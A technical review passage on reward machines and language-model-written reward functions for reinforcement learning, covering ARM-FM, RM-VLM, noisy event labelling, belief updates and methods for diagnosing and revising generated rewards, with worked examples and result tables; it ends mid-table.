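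Suppose two automata fit the examples so far, one with the drying rule and one without it. Only one of them accepts the sequence "blue, yellow", so the algorithm queries the model about that sequence, and a yes or no rules out one automaton. If the model answers that it is unsure, the algorithm tries a different sequence. Results were worse when the model had to answer yes or no, because it guessed about cases the description did not cover.

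The system needed both the language model, Mixtral 8x7B, and two demonstrations to find a good automaton. The demonstrations show the robot going out of its way to dry off after it slips. Even when the prompt contained all three rules, the system needed 5 to 15 rounds of analysing the demonstrations. In a transcript in the paper, Mixtral usually checks only one of the three rules before it answers, which may be part of the reason. Without querying Mixtral, the system never found an automaton that scored as well as the true one.

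The final automaton is always consistent with the examples the algorithm received. However, it only accepts or rejects, so a designer still has to attach rewards to it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues did not train a reinforcement learning agent with it. They chose short questions partly because when they first tried to get a whole automaton from a language model, the results looked random. That finding is out of date, since newer models can write small machines directly.

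### Writing the whole machine

In ARM-FM, a foundation model writes the stages, transitions, rewards and labelling function from a description of the task. The first prompt gives the model the role of generator and specifies a compact reward machine with frequent rewards. The machine's events should be conditions such as "has key" rather than actions such as "pick up", and each event's name must be a valid Python function name.

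A second prompt tells the model to act as a critic and check that the machine covers events such as losing an item, penalises lost progress, enforces the right order and does not allow reward hacking. The critic either approves the machine or lists corrections for the generator. Another pair of prompts produces and checks the labelling functions. A person can replace the critic in any round, and the generator then receives the person's comment along with all earlier attempts and criticisms.

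*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) also uses a language model to write the reward machine. The model first lists the events that a set of tasks needs, then splits each task into smaller machines and combines them. RM-VLM detects events in images, while ARM-FM detects them from the environment's variables.

ARM-FM also gives every stage a written instruction, such as "pick up a blue key". A language model turns the instruction into a vector, and the policy chooses its action from the observation and this vector. The vectors for "pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" are close together, so the policy can apply what it has learned about one instruction to the other. A stage number would only show the policy how far it has got in one task, because stage 1 of that task has nothing to do with stage 1 of another.

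### What ARM-FM's agents learned

Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested the system in four groups of environments and averaged the results over three training runs. The table compares agents with and without the reward machine, and lists what a person had to change.

| Environment | With the machine | Without it | Correction by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, several grid sizes | Higher reward at every size | Lower reward | None |
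| UnlockPickup | Solved | Not reported | Added the event of dropping the key |
| BlockedUnlockPickup, where a ball blocks the door | Nearly perfect | No progress | None |
| KeyCorridor, where the key is in a side room | Nearly perfect | No progress | Asked for more intermediate rewards |
| UnlockToUnlock, with two keys and two doors | Nearly perfect | No progress | Not reported |
| Craftium, a 3D world like Minecraft | Mined the diamond consistently | Almost no progress | None |
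| Meta-World, five robot arm tasks | Higher success on most tasks | Lower success | Rescaled the rewards |
| XLand-MiniGrid, up to ten tasks at once | High success | Fell as tasks were added | None |

On the three MiniGrid tasks where the third column shows no progress, a curiosity bonus did not help either. In Craftium, the agent has to collect wood, stone and iron before it can mine the diamond, and GPT-4o produced the correct order without help. On the robot tasks, the reward machine's events were suitable, but the sizes of its rewards were not. Before a person rescaled them, agents learned to grasp the object and then leave it where it was.

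The critic misses some errors. As printed, the Craftium machine attaches three of its four rewards to transitions that do not exist. For example, getting stone leads from stage 1 to stage 2, but the reward for stone is listed under a move from stage 0 to stage 1. This machine would reward only getting wood. The agents learned the whole sequence, so their training code probably differed from the printed version. A few lines of code could check that every reward belongs to an existing transition and that every transition leads to a listed stage.

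For XLand-MiniGrid, open language models wrote reward machines, labelling code and instructions for 1,000 tasks. Larger models made fewer mistakes, as judged by another language model. The researchers then trained each agent on one, three, five or ten of the tasks. Agents that received the rewards without the instructions struggled, and agents that received only the instructions did even worse. No agent received a plain stage number, so the experiment shows that a policy needs to know its stage, but not whether the stage has to be described in words.

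A transfer test gives better evidence that the words help. The researchers trained an agent on two tasks, then gave it the reward machine for a third task with similar subgoals. The agent solved the new task without further training, which it could hardly have done with stage numbers. But the paper presents this as a demonstration and gives no success rate over many new tasks, so it is unclear how often such transfer works.

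ARM-FM's agents learn only from the stage they are in. Its MiniGrid agents use a deep Q-network, which can also learn from imagined steps, so Toro Icarte and colleagues' method would be simple to add and might reduce the training these agents need.

Of the three approaches, ARM-FM's suits a designer who has a task description and readable state variables but no reward. Short questions are safer if demonstrations are available and the rules are easier to judge case by case than to write down. The solver makes sense when the environment already gives rewards but nobody has written down the reasons for them.

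### Whether the machine changes the best policy

Creus Castanyer and colleagues state that a policy that is optimal with the reward machine is also optimal for the original sparse reward if no cycle of stages has a positive total reward and the final reward is greater than the total reward of any run that does not finish. They give only a proof sketch, which treats the machine's rewards as a kind of potential-based shaping.

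The UnlockPickup machine does not exactly match potential-based shaping when the agent discounts its rewards. Potential-based shaping subtracts a little reward for each step the agent carries the key, but the machine gives 0.1 for picking the key up and nothing while the agent carries it. With γ = 0.99, an agent that drops the key one step after picking it up therefore gains 0.1 − 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.001. This is harmless by itself, since picking up and dropping the key forever earns about 0.05 in total, less than the 0.1 for picking it up once and keeping it.

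A rewarded detour can do more damage. Suppose the goal is 20 steps away and gives a reward of 1. The machine also gives 0.1 for picking up a ball that the task does not require. The ball is 5 steps away, but picking it up makes the trip to the goal 10 steps longer.

| Route | Discounted reward for the goal | Discounted reward for the ball | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.818 | 0 | 0.818 |
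| By way of the ball | 0.740 | 0.095 | 0.835 |

This machine has no cycles, and its final reward is ten times the bonus, so it meets both conditions. Yet adding it changes the best policy from going straight to the goal to taking the detour. The proposition is therefore false for discounted returns, which ARM-FM's agents maximise.

The sketch does support a weaker claim. Without discounting, an agent cannot collect unlimited reward by looping through a machine that has no positive cycles. If the final reward is also large enough, a run that finishes earns more than one that does not, unless the finishing run incurs large penalties on the way. An agent that can be sure of finishing will then finish, though not necessarily by the shortest route. If success depends on chance, the agent may still accept a lower chance of success to collect more intermediate reward.

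The researchers also report that none of their machines has a positive cycle, but the Meta-World machine printed in the paper has one. It gives a reward of 0.2 when the robot's hand is near the object and 0.4 for grasping it. When the arm lets go, the machine returns to its first stage but subtracts only 0.4, so each round of approaching, grasping and releasing earns 0.2. Before discounting, 15 rounds earn 3.0, more than the 2.9 for completing the task. A penalty of 0.6 for letting go would remove this incentive. The paper doesn't report any agent repeating the cycle to collect reward.

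KeyCorridor's machine has a different problem, which is that the agent can collect 0.55 in rewards before reaching the final reward of 0.5. The machine meets the condition on the final reward only if the environment's own reward counts as well. A program could check both conditions quickly, because these machines have at most six stages.

A designer who wants the full guarantee can give each stage a potential and add γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to the task's own reward at every step. For UnlockPickup, the potentials could be 0, 0.1 and 0.3, with the potential set to 0 whenever the episode ends. The shaping theorem applies because the stage is part of the state. Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate potentials automatically by treating the machine as a small environment in which the agent can trigger any event at will. In their experiments, this shaping sped up ordinary Q-learning in grid worlds but did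 not help in environments with continuous states.

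## Detecting a reward machine's events in code or images

A reward machine is only as reliable as its labelling function, the component that detects which events have happened. Suppose the UnlockPickup agent is holding the key in front of the locked door, and the labelling function wrongly labels the door as open. The machine moves to stage 2 and gives a reward of 0.2, although the agent has not opened the door. No transition leads back from stage 2, so for the rest of the episode the policy receives the instruction to pick up a box it cannot reach.

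Misreading one step gives one wrong reward in a reward function without memory, but it can leave a reward machine in the wrong state for the rest of the episode. A detector with an independent 1% chance of a false report at each step makes at least one false report in 63% of 100-step episodes. Missing an event does less harm if the condition lasts, as an open door does, because the detector can still catch it at the next step. If the detector misses a pickup, the machine may not advance for the rest of the episode.

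Toro Icarte and colleagues assumed that event detectors never fail, which they acknowledged is unrealistic for many real problems. Most methods that infer a reward machine from experience assume this too, so a falsely detected event can lead them to infer the wrong machine. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) let the solver that infers the machine leave some episodes unexplained, at a penalty, so that it mainly fits episodes with reliable labels. Their agents did about as well as agents with handwritten machines.

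### Code, formulas and trained classifiers

Code that reads the simulator's variables comes closest to a perfect detector. The labelling functions that Creus Castanyer and colleagues generated for ARM-FM work this way. Code can still test the wrong condition, but it makes the same mistake every time, so you can usually find the mistake by running the code on a few recorded episodes whose events are known.

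Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, remove the need for a separate labelling function. In an ordinary reward machine, a transition depends on an event such as "at the desk", which separate code detects. In a symbolic reward machine, the transition has a formula over the environment's variables, such as 2 ≤ x < 3 and 5 ≤ y < 6. The environment only has to return its state and reward, as standard environments already do. A solver can also check that no two formulas leading out of a stage hold at once, which is much harder when the conditions are written in arbitrary Python.

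Someone still has to specify where the desk is, unless the environment already gives rewards. If it does, Krug and Neider's learning algorithm can infer the reward machine from episodes, much as Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues' solver does, and can also set the limits of each interval. This removes much of the manual work when the state is a short list of meaningful numbers, but it helps little with camera images, because no simple interval of pixel brightness identifies an open door.

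Where no such variables exist, a designer can train a classifier to detect the events. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) trained one on recordings with correct labels for every state, then used it for any machine built from the same events. They used 5,000 recordings of random behaviour in GeoGrid, an 8×8 grid with coloured triangles and circles, and 350 recordings of a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes. They also trained a second network on the same data to estimate how close each state is to each event, and turned its estimates into a shaping reward.

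The robot learned to pick up all three boxes in order with a 100% success rate, although it handled at most one box in any recording. Without the shaping reward for progress towards each event, it never succeeded at any of the three robot tasks. Li and colleagues also trained a network to predict each task's reward directly from the same recordings. On the robot tasks, agents trained on its predictions earned almost no real reward, even though their predicted rewards were high.

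The labels in these experiments came from handwritten code, so the researchers already had the detector that the classifier was meant to replace. Without such code, people would have to label the recordings, and the GeoGrid set alone contains about 500,000 states. The robot's observations were lists of positions rather than images. The system treats all of the classifier's labels as correct, which worked because the classifier was nearly perfect on GeoGrid.

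### From a sentence to labelled images

Parac and Ardon's RM-VLM gets its labels from a vision-language model instead of from people. It uses Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, for both the language and image steps.

A language model writes reward machines more reliably when the task is split into smaller machines. For the task of opening a drawer and a window in either order, the model failed in all ten attempts to write one complete machine but succeeded in all ten when asked for separate machines. When the model also had to choose the events itself, it produced a correct machine in 114 of 120 attempts across 12 tasks. The other six were malformed, for example with two transitions that could apply at once, so a program could reject them and request replacements.

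The model then labels recorded episodes, one event at a time. Each prompt for the grid and robot environments contains a description of the scene, one image where the event is true, one where it is false, and the frames to label. In the robot environment, the model receives every tenth frame and software fills in the labels between them. In a 3D environment where objects vanish when the agent picks them up, the model reports when each object disappears, and software matches that time to the nearest pickup action. Labelling took between 30 and 125 GPU-hours per environment.

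Accuracy varied widely between events. In the robot environment, the model was right in 99.3% of frames about whether the cube was in the drawer, but in only 59.0% about whether the window was fully open. The window was open in 36% of frames, so always answering "no" would have been more accurate, at 64%.

### A probability for each stage

Because labels can be wrong, RM-VLM keeps a probability for every stage, called a belief, and updates it after each label. The update requires three numbers for each event: the true-positive rate (how often the label is positive when the event holds), the false-positive rate (how often the label is positive when the event does not hold) and the prior p (the probability of the event before seeing the label).

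Suppose the machine is certainly in one stage, and a single event leads to the next. With a true-positive rate of 90%, a false-positive rate of 5% and a prior of 10%, a positive label gives the next stage a probability of

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p)) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045) = 0.67.

With a prior of 1%, the probability that a positive label is correct is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495) = 0.15, so most positive labels for such a rare event are false alarms. The table continues the example for a condition that lasts once it begins, such as an open door.

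| Labels so far | Next stage, prior 10% | Next stage, prior 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 15% |
| Positive, positive | 98% | 78% |
| Positive, negative | 20% | 2% |

The language model also supplies the prior by answering, for each stage, whether a condition already holds and whether a single action could change it. The prior can link events. In GeoGrid, every object has both a colour and a shape, so a label of "red" without a shape is suspicious. In the researchers' example of a machine that waits for a red object, "red" alone leaves 94% of the probability on the current stage, while "red" and "circle" together put 84% on the next.

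The agent's reward is the change in the expected total reward that the machine has given so far. If reaching the next stage is worth 1 and has a prior probability of 10%, the first positive label gives the agent 0.67. A second label adds 0.31 if it is positive or subtracts 0.47 if it is negative. Before discounting, these rewards add up to the system's final estimate of the machine's total reward, so a false event that later labels contradict adds little to the sum.

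Simpler ways of updating a belief can go badly wrong. *Independent belief updating* treats each step's label probabilities as unrelated to earlier ones. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) describes an agent that keeps digging in a cell with a 30% chance of containing gold. After k digs, the estimated chance that it has found gold is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, or 97% after ten, although digging in the same place again reveals nothing new. In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), a cleaning robot wanders outside a kitchen until its belief that all the chores are done is close to 1.

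RM-VLM's prior should reduce this problem, because it gives sudden changes in lasting conditions a low probability. But the update still assumes that labelling mistakes in different frames are independent. If the vision-language model labels a shadow as an open door in every frame from one position, two frames are enough to reach the 98% in the table. Labelling every tenth frame and filling in the labels between them makes such runs of identical mistakes more likely.

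### Progress rewards and online training

RM-VLM can also reward progress towards the next event. It uses Generative Value Learning to estimate progress from shuffled video frames, then applies the estimate as a potential. On GeoGrid, this sometimes sped up early learning but did not improve final results. One problem is that an agent between a red circle and a blue triangle can seem close to a red triangle that is on the far side of the grid. This happens because progress towards "red and triangle" is calculated as the smaller of the progress towards "red" and the progress towards "triangle".

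Dividing the task into stages makes these progress estimates more accurate. For the task of reaching a triangle and then a circle, estimates for the whole task had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the true order of the frames. Using the event labels to split the video at the triangle before estimating progress raised the correlation to 0.99.

For agents that learn online, RM-VLM trains a small image classifier to reproduce the large model's labels, which avoids querying the large model at every step. On GeoGrid, the classifier was more accurate than the large model and had almost no false positives, presumably because the large model's mistakes were scattered enough to average out. On the robot's window, where the large model's mistakes were more systematic, the classifier was right in only 58.3% of frames.

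Agents trained online with this classifier matched agents trained with Li and colleagues' method on true labels. However, Parac and Ardon tested online training only on GeoGrid, where the labels are nearly perfect. In the other two environments, agents learned from fixed recordings, so they could not seek out images that trigger false events.

### What the agents learned

The main tests compare RM-VLM with three methods that learn from the same recordings without a reward machine. One imitates the recorded behaviour, one uses Generative Value Learning's progress estimates as the reward, and one has the vision-language model judge when the whole task is complete. The table shows success rates without the optional progress reward. The last column shows RM-VLM's results with true labels.

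| Environment | Task | Best of the three | RM-VLM | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid | Three triangles in order | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| | The same, repeatedly* | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| | All six objects, with rules on order | 0% | 98% | 99% |
| | Three colours, avoiding triangles | 15% | 95% | 95% |
| Robot arm (OGBench-Scene) | Open drawer and window | 73% | 98% | 98% |
| | Close and lock both | 10% | 53% | 97% |
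| | Put cube in drawer | 6% | 87% | 86% |
| | Put cube in drawer, open window | 2% | 73% | 72% |
| 3D room (MiniWorld-Pickup) | Three boxes in order | 21% | 74% | 75% |
| | All six objects, with rules on order | 25% | 74% | 74% |
| | Three balls in order, avoiding boxes | 18% | 56% | 58% |
| | Ball, box, ball | 44% | 93% | 93% |

*Laps completed, as a share of those completed with true labels.

Labelling errors made a large difference only when the robot had to close and lock both the drawer and the window. A different learning algorithm reached 92% on that task with the same labels, though it did worse on the two cube tasks. In the 3D room, using true labels instead of detected ones barely helped, so the remaining failures there come from learning rather than detection.

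The comparison favours RM-VLM in some ways, but these advantages probably don't explain such large gaps between the methods. RM-VLM's agents used events, machines and priors written by experts, although the language model reproduced these almost every time. In GeoGrid and the 3D room, the recordings contained plenty of useful behaviour because they came from a program that usually pursued one of the test tasks, but all the methods learned from them.

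The belief's contribution is harder to determine on the robot. When Parac and Ardon treated every label as correct, the success rate for opening the drawer and window fell from 98% to 59%, but those agents also had simpler machines, without separate stages for unlocking. The full version rewards unlocking, which the model detects with at least 97% accuracy. That reward may explain part of the 98% success rate, since the labels for the open window are poor.

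### How much label noise the belief can absorb

A cleaner test used GeoGrid, where all versions had the same machine. Parac and Ardon started with true labels and flipped each one with a fixed probability, both in training and in testing. These are the success rates on two tasks:

| Task | Labels flipped | Labels treated as correct | Independent updating | RM-VLM's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six objects, with rules on order | 0.5% | 84% | 74% | 91% |
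| | 2% | 55% | 0% | 79% |
| | 5% | 16% | 0% | 52% |
| Three colours, avoiding triangles | 0.5% | 82% | 80% | 90% |
| | 2% | 70% | 75% | 85% |
| | 5% | 42% | 59% | 79% |

A 2% error rate in GeoGrid means about five wrong labels per episode, because each step has five labels and the recorded episodes average 47 steps. When labels were treated as correct, these errors put the machine in the wrong stage in 46% of episodes on the six-object task. The belief helped most when the error rate was highest, but it did not restore the results of clean labels. The errors were independent, as the belief update assumes, so the experiment does not show how well the belief works when a model repeatedly misreads the same view.

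### Where the error rates come from

RM-VLM needs the true- and false-positive rates for each event. Parac and Ardon estimate them by comparing the model's labels with true ones on "a small set of labelled trajectories", but do not give the set's size. By a standard statistical estimate, measuring a true-positive rate of about 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 independent cases where the event is true. In the 3D room, each pickup event occurs in about 1% of frames, so finding that many might require checking 14,000 frames, or about 100 episodes.

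The error-rate estimates do not have to be exact. On the six-object task with 2% of labels flipped, assuming half or double the true rate lowered success by at most two percentage points. With 5% flipped, assuming half the true rate was harmless, but assuming double reduced success to zero because the belief became too spread out to learn from. If this holds elsewhere, it is safer to underestimate the error rate than to overestimate it.

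The experiments used far more ground truth to choose which version of each policy to keep. On the robot tasks, the researchers tested the policy 50 times during each training run, on 50 episodes each time, and kept the version with the highest true success rate. This required the true outcomes of 2,500 episodes per run, which are easy to get in a simulator but hard to get on a real robot.

Even a small labelled set is useful before any training, because it shows which events the model can't detect. Going by the published accuracy figures, the window-open label has a true-positive rate of about 40% and a false-positive rate of about 30%, so a positive label would raise a prior of 10% to only 13%. Such a label provides little information however the belief is updated, so the designer should look for another sign of the same event or add a sensor. In this environment, the handles turn red when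 locked, which is why the model detects locking much better than opening.

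## Finding out why a generated reward fails and repairing it

A generated reward can have faults other than mislabelled events. The training record often contains clues to them, provided it includes the task score and the value of each reward component as well as the total reward.

| Training record | Likely cause | What to check | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rises, success stays low | The agent can collect a bonus repeatedly, or earns more by not finishing | Which component the reward comes from | Pay the bonus once, or turn it into a potential |
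| Both stay near zero | A condition never holds, or the bonuses are too small or too hard to reach | Whether each component ever rose above zero | Correct the condition, raise the bonus or reward an easier step |
| Learning stops at an early stage | The reward for one stage discourages the next | The furthest stage reached in each episode | Lower the earlier reward, or stop paying it once the stage is over |
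| Both rise, but the behaviour is wrong | The code measures something other than what the instruction describes | Videos of the agent | Measure the right quantity |

*Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the first pattern. A language model's reward for a scissors task included a term for the scissors being open, and the agent held them slightly open to keep collecting that reward without completing the task. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the third. A simulated humanoid had to catch a basketball and throw it into the basket, but the reward for catching discouraged it from trying to throw.

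None of these patterns proves the cause. For example, an agent that has learned to pick up the key and open the door but has not yet found the goal also has high reward and a low success rate.

### A bonus the agent can collect at every step

The most common cause of the first pattern is a bonus for being in a good situation rather than for getting into it. If the DoorKey reward gives 0.1 on every step that the agent holds the key, then with γ = 0.99, holding it forever yields a discounted return of 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, while finishing gives at most 1. A time limit hardly helps, since holding the key for 300 steps still yields 9.5.

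If the goal is 20 steps away, an agent that goes there collects the bonus on each of the 20 steps and then a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The table compares the two choices under three ways of rewarding the key, counting from when the agent picks up the key.

| Reward for the key | Hold it forever | Go to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on every step | 10.00 | 2.64 |
| 0.1 once | 0.10 | 0.92 |
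| A potential of 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.82 |

Either repair makes finishing the better choice, as long as the potential returns to zero when the episode ends.

Lowering the bonus also works if it goes low enough. For a bonus b and a goal n steps away, finishing is better when

b(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ > b/(1 − γ),

which simplifies to b < 1 − γ. The distance drops out. With γ = 0.99 the bonus must stay below 0.01, and with γ = 0.999 below 0.001. DoorKey's own reward for a slow success is less than 1, so the limit there is lower still.

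### Revising a reward after short training runs

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang and colleagues automated this kind of diagnosis and tested it on nine MiniGrid tasks and four tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In the main experiments, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 wrote the rewards. A new PPO agent trained on each reward for a short probe, which lasted 500 episodes in MiniGrid and 200 in MuJoCo. If the agent succeeded in at least 95% of episodes, the search stopped. Otherwise a program applied three rules to the training record:

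| Warning | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Mean reward above 0.5 and success below 20% |
| Shaping too weak | Mean reward below 0.1 and success below 10% |
| Plateau | Success between 10% and 70%, and a change of less than 5 points after more than 1,000 episodes |

Haiku then received its previous code, the success rate, the mean reward and any warnings. The prompt also included a fixed list of common failures, with advice to avoid per-step bonuses, an explanation of MiniGrid's action numbers and a warning that a bonus of 0.1 may be too small. After at most three revisions, a new agent trained on the final reward, for 3,000 episodes in MiniGrid.

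In one DoorKey run on the 8×8 grid, Haiku's first reward gave 0.2 for the key, 0.25 for the door and 0.01 per step for holding the key. The last bonus was exactly at the limit for γ = 0.99, and the agent had a 29% success rate in the probe. The first revision removed that bonus and rewarded the agent for getting further to the right than before, which raised success to 67%. The second increased the key and door bonuses to 0.5 and added more rewards for exploring, which raised success to 78%. The last revision dropped the continuous exploration rewards and penalised the agent for going 60 steps without making progress. With this version, the agent reached 99% after full training, though some of that final rise may come from training six times as long.

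The table shows average success rates over ten runs, each with its own generated reward.

| Task | No shaping | First generated reward | After revision | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
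| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| MultiRoom | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Reacher (MuJoCo) | 65.0% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% |
| FetchReach (MuJoCo) | 6.5% | 7.5% | 12.8% | 8.0% |

The large gains were on DoorKey 8×8 and KeyCorridor, where the task has clear stages and the sparse reward alone rarely works. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did better without a generated reward, even a revised one.

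ARM-FM's agents solved BlockedUnlockPickup with a generated reward machine, so Wang and colleagues' conclusion that reward shaping alone cannot solve the task is too strong. Those agents used a different learning algorithm and also received a description of the current stage. When even a hand-written reward fails, the learner or the training budget is a more likely cause than the reward code.

### What produced the gain

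Besides diagnosis, the revised rewards benefited from the fixed list of failures, extra attempts and extra training episodes, which the first generated rewards lacked. Wang and colleagues tested each of these three other factors.

Extra training episodes explain little of the improvement. Agents without shaping reached 4.7% on DoorKey 8×8 after training for the full 4,500 episodes that revision can use, while agents with the first generated reward reached 57.9%.

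The fixed list explains a lot. This table shows results for three versions of the revision prompt:

| Information for the revision | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and mean reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, with the fixed list of failures | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, with the list and the warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The differences between the last two rows could be due to chance. On DoorKey, most of the gap comes from a single run without the warnings that ended at 1%. The warnings may help, but the experiment gives good evidence only for the list.

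In a stricter comparison, the first prompt included advice on reward design and a full description of the interface. Each revised reward started from the same code and random seed as the unrevised one.

| Model | Task | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
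| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey 8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but the tests had little power, so revision may still help. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, four of the ten runs improved and six stayed the same. An exact test on four differences cannot give a p-value below 0.125, because all four would have the same sign by chance in 2 of 16 cases. The better prompt clearly left less to repair. It raised Haiku's first rewards from 58.3% to 79.2% on DoorKey and from 31.2% to 52.1% on KeyCorridor.

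The 86.7% on KeyCorridor also looks optimistic. Smaller reruns with the same settings averaged between 35% and 71%.

Choosing among several rewards did almost as well as diagnosis. The best of three independent rewards, chosen by probe results, led to 92.3% on DoorKey 8×8, 60.1% on KeyCorridor and the same 24.3% on UnlockPickup. A small Eureka-style search, with two first attempts and two revisions, averaged slightly higher than diagnosis on DoorKey and KeyCorridor, though again the difference could be due to chance. A sensible routine is therefore to put the list of failures in the first prompt, generate a few rewards and revise the best one only if it still falls short.

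### When the diagnosis is wrong

The reward-hacking rule can flag real progress as reward hacking. If a reward gives 0.3 for the key and 0.3 for the door, an agent that has mastered both but rarely reaches the goal earns about 0.6 per episode and triggers the warning. The language model may then remove the bonuses that were working. This is a particular risk for the last revision, which goes into full training without a probe of its own. Keeping the best reward so far, instead of the latest, would limit the damage.

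Wang and colleagues removed each rule in turn and ran each version three times. Removing the reward-hacking rule raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, which they took as a sign of false alarms. But removing the plateau rule lowered success from 71% to 18%, even though that rule cannot apply to a 500-episode probe. That 53-point drop can only be chance, so the 29-point rise is also weak evidence. Their tests of different thresholds have the same problem.

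The failure is clearer on the locomotion tasks HalfCheetah and Hopper, two simulated running robots with no success criterion. The recorded success rate was therefore always zero, even when HalfCheetah's reward was around 2,000. The reward-hacking warning appeared in every round, and Haiku kept removing useful parts of the reward. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that compares the two halves of the probe and warns if the average return fell by more than 10% or changed by less than 5%.

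The new rules stopped the false alarms but brought no reliable gain. HalfCheetah's average return was 2,215 with the new rules and 2,190 with the first generated reward. Hopper mainly needed more training. The new rules gave 472 there, while an agent that trained on the environment's own reward for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000 reached 882.

### Whether to change the reward or train again

When a run fails, the designer has to work out whether the reward or bad luck in training was the cause. Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five generated rewards and five random seeds, then estimated how much of the variation in results came from the reward and how much from the seed.

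| Task | Choice of reward | Training seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper | 7% | 30% | 63% |

The remainder includes cases where a reward works with some seeds but not others. On DoorKey 8×8, a reward that failed once would usually fail again, so trying a new reward is a better use of time than a second run. On Hopper, one run is weak evidence about the reward, so a designer who rewrites it after each bad result is mostly reacting to noise.

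These shares are rough estimates. With 25 runs per task, the 95% interval is 66% to 100% for DoorKey's reward share and 0% to 90% for KeyCorridor's. The shares also depend on which model writes the rewards. With the fuller prompt, results on DoorKey 8×8 had a standard deviation of 42 points for Haiku's first rewards but less than 2 points for DeepSeek's, so DeepSeek's results had little variation to explain.

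### Failures that the success rate hides

The fourth pattern does not show up in the numbers if the success test is as loose as the reward, as it was for Motif's hallucinated oracle. Lee and colleagues found several such cases with a simulated humanoid. In one, the robot was instructed to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. With Eureka's reward, it learned to throw the package there. The benchmark counted this as a success, and the component histories that Eureka gave its language model showed no problem.

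Lee and colleagues' system, RDA, adds videos to the feedback. It splits the instruction into subtasks, trains a policy on each candidate reward and has a vision-language model score every subtask in recordings of that policy. The model also explains its scores, and the explanations guide the next revision of the reward.

On the package task, RDA's robot soon succeeded every time, but it did so by leaning on the box with its torso. The vision-language model reported weak hand contact. RDA then multiplied the reward for moving the box by the contact of whichever hand was touching it less, so pushing with the torso or one hand no longer earned that reward. Over the next rounds, the instruction-following score rose from 0.30 to 0.68.

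Across four humanoid tasks, the two systems had different strengths:

| System | Success | Agreement with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| RDA | 0.42 | 0.70 |

GPT-4.1 judged the agreement from videos, and GPT-5 guided RDA's revisions, so the two models may miss some of the same errors. Still, a separate test supports analyzing the videos. Adding video analysis to an improved version of Eureka raised average success from 0.55 to 0.83 and agreement from 0.35 to 0.82 on the package task and a charger-insertion task.

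A person can do the same job by watching a few episodes. Videos also help with failures that are visible in the numbers, because two rewards with similar totals may have failed in different ways. They are less useful for finding out which reward component caused the behaviour. Yang and colleagues test this by changing the components' weights, retraining the agent and recording the effect on the task score. This gives better evidence than a correlation within one run, but every change of weights requires another training run.

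### Rewards that only help a better agent

A reward can be correct and still fail because the agent is not yet good enough to benefit from it. A reward for turning a screw precisely gives no guidance to a robot that can't hold the screwdriver. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, therefore test rewards on partly trained agents. Their method, RHyVE, works as follows:

1. Save the agent at some point in training, including its policy, value estimates and optimiser settings.
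2. Make a copy for each candidate reward and train each copy briefly on its own reward.
3. Measure all the copies with the same task score, and repeat the test to see whether the same reward wins.
4. Do this at several points in training. If one reward keeps winning, use it throughout. If an early winner gives way to a stable later one, switch between them. If the results are unclear, don't switch.

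Every copy starts from the same agent, so differences in earlier exploration cannot favour one reward over another. Wu and colleagues call a result reliable if one reward wins at least 75% of the repeats and the lower confidence bound on its lead is above 0.01.

The main task was opening a cabinet drawer with a robot arm, using three rewards that included a dense one for early training and one closer to the real task. At step 500 of training, none of the four test lengths gave a reliable result. At step 1,000, the two longest did. This supports the idea that early comparisons can mislead. But reliability did not simply increase with the agent's skill, since no test length gave a reliable result at step 2,000. At step 1,500, the two shortest tests and the longest one all gave reliable results but ranked different rewards first.

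Wu and colleagues then compared fixed schedules over eight runs:

| Training | Best success score | Final success score |
|---|---|---|
| Task-like reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| The same, with extra training equal to the cost of the tests | 0.339 | 0.019 |
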